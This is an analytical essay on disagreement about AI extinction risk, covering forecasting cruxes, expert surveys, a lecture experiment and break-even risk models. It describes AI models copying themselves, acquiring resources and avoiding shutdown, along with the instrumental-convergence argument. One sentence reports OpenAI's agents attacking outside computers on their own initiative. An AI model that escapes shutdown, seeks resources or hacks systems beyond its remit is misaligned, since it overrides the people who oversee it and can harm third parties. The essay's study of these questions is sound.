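One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. A yes would raise the concerned participant's estimate to 30.5% and a no would lower it to 19.4%, while the sceptic's would stay at about 0.2% either way. Both thought a no was more likely, so the expected gap between them would shrink by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

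The two would therefore move closer mainly if the concerned participant became less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly to a yes. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but thought a yes had only a 1% chance of happening.

Most of the questions run until 2030, but some have already produced results:

- **A famous mathematical problem.** The question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's remaining problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and the median concerned participant 10%. It happened in November 2026, with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
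- **Alignment researchers changing their minds.** The question was whether at least three of five named researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. Two of the five are Soares and Christiano. Given their recent warnings, a yes would probably require all of the other three.
- **Shutting down a system that seeks power.** This requires developers to try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it does something like hacking on its own initiative. The attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computers is that kind of behaviour, but it counts only if OpenAI responded by trying to disable the system.
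- **An international pause.** Governments haven't agreed to an enforced pause of at least six months. If they had, the concerned group's median estimate would have been 9%.

AI has advanced faster at mathematics than either experts or superforecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. AI systems were good enough to win one by 2025, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

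Yet the participants had said that such successes would hardly affect their views on extinction. If AI solved one of the famous problems, the sceptics' median estimate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be 20% instead of 24%. They cared much more about whether AI would behave dangerously and whether anyone could control it.

Each group also cared most about the opinions of people like its own members. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate of the risk to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

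People may be poor judges of how they would react to future events. Concerned participants estimated existential risk after two hypothetical AI disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical one, below the 25% they started with. Some may have decided that early disasters would frighten governments into action.

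Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for the risk of extinction. Ten said a year of more than 15% global growth before 2070 would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Such growth could be a sign that people can control powerful AI, or that AI has become powerful enough to escape control.

### Whether knowledge and persuasion close the gap

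*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts and graduate students that found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off, and that others overstate the danger. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* links the tool view to low estimates of the risk and the agent view to high ones.

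The least worried experts also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Many experts may therefore have rejected the case for expecting extinction without knowing one of its main steps.

But knowledge may not be the cause, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample is also weak, since only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence that ignorance isn't the full explanation, because its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and could explain them well.

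The two camps in Field's survey also agreed in part. While 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have thought that the risks are overstated but still deserve researchers' concern.

A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 tested how an audience responds to the case for expecting AI to cause extinction. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after, estimating the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

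The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The 15 people who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

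This pattern fits the results of the adversarial collaboration. An hour of argument can change newcomers' views, while people who already know the arguments mostly keep theirs. The newcomers also became more confident, but they had just listened to a persuasive advocate, so their second answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Kestin and Soares wrote the study themselves. They surveyed people only on the day, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

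The lecture also gives a reason to doubt that knowledge alone makes people worried. Before it began, audience members who knew a lot about the subject gave no higher estimates than those who knew little. The audience was unusual, but this result contrasts with Field's survey of experts, in which the least informed were the least concerned.

### Why agreeing on the risk would not be enough

Even if the two groups agreed on the size of the risk, they might disagree about what to do. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Bostrom would accept much larger risks on behalf of people alive today. So someone who puts the risk at 1% may want to stop AI while someone who puts it at 25% wants to go ahead.

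Several of the best-known positions depend less on the size of the risk than on something else:

| Who | Conclusion | Input it depends on most | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Ban superintelligence | A near-certain risk of extinction with present methods | A reliable way to control what an AI aims for |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Make society more resilient instead of restricting who builds AI | Slow adoption, human control, and the view that nobody can estimate the risk | AI gaining great power before it has proved reliable |
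| Bostrom | Accept even a high risk for people alive today, often after a short wait | Much longer lives after success, with no weight on future generations | Small gains in lifespan, or concern for humanity's survival |
| Jones | Accept a few percent for wealth alone, and far more if AI doubles lifespans | How quickly extra income loses its value, and whether AI prevents other deaths | Weaker diminishing returns, or no gain in lifespan |
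| Aaronson | Accept up to about 2% for answers to the greatest questions | How much those answers are worth | A higher estimate of the risk, or larger benefits |
| Häggström | Don't launch without the agreement of most people | The right to decide | An informed majority in favour |

New evidence about the risk would matter most to Yudkowsky and Soares. If someone convinced them that careful engineering had cut it to 1%, they would lose their main argument for a ban. Häggström would have less to fear at 1%, but he would still ask who had agreed to it. Bostrom's conclusion would change more if ageing turned out to be very hard to treat than if the risk rose from 10% to 20%.

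A more careful survey wouldn't sway Narayanan and Kapoor unless it also showed that forecasters can estimate this kind of risk.

### One risk, opposite verdicts

Suppose that everyone accepts a 10% risk of extinction from launching superintelligence, the level that Hubinger's estimate exceeds. Whether going ahead is better than never launching then depends on the break-even risk. The table applies some of the break-even risks from the earlier models, with one new calculation that gives the worst outcome extra weight:

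| Assumptions | Break-even risk | At a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones: 10% growth, gamma of 2 | 4.9% | Stop |
| Jones: 10% growth, gamma of 1.5 | about 10% | Too close to call |
| Jones: 10% growth, gamma of 1.01 | 35% | Go |
| Jones: 10% growth, gamma of 2, death rate halved | 29% | Go |
| The same, with squared probabilities | 16% | Go |
| Bostrom: 20 more years of life, with discounting and diminishing returns | 11% | Go, barely |
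| The same, with squared probabilities | about 6% | Stop |
| Bostrom: lives of 1,400 years, with discounting and diminishing returns | 35% | Go |
| 20 more years of life, with lost years counting ten times as much | 4.8% | Stop |
| Future generations: AI raises the chance of a long future from 90% to 99% | 9% | Stop |
| The same, and AI makes that future twice as good | 55% | Go |
| Aaronson's limit for answers to the greatest questions | 2% | Stop |

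Even with the probability of extinction fixed at 10%, the better choice depends on other assumptions. Going ahead is better in six cases, stopping is better in five, and one is too close to call. In Jones's model, the better choice changes if AI also halves the death rate. In Bostrom's, it changes if AI adds only 20 years of life and people are cautious about the worst outcome.

Probability still matters a great deal. Going ahead is better in all twelve cases at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, but in only four at the concerned group's estimate of 20%. The two groups would reach opposite verdicts in the other eight even if they shared every other assumption. Better evidence about the risk would settle some disputes, especially between people who expect moderate benefits.

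Every break-even risk in the table is at least 2%, so the sceptics who called 1% too high need a reason that the table leaves out. They may care greatly about future generations and expect AI to improve the long-run future only slightly, which can push the break-even risk below 1%. Or they may object to imposing the risk without consent, which no break-even figure can capture. Häggström could reject the launch in all twelve cases for that second reason.

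Even when launching is better than never launching, waiting may be better still. In the simplified waiting model, the risk from launching starts at 10%, and safety work reduces it at a rate of 10% a year. People who want to live to see a successful launch have the best chance, 90%, if it happens immediately. Waiting 23 years would cut that chance to 56%, because many of them would die first. But for someone who cares about humanity's survival and expects other dangers to carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the best wait is 23 years, which raises humanity's chance of surviving from 90% to 97%.
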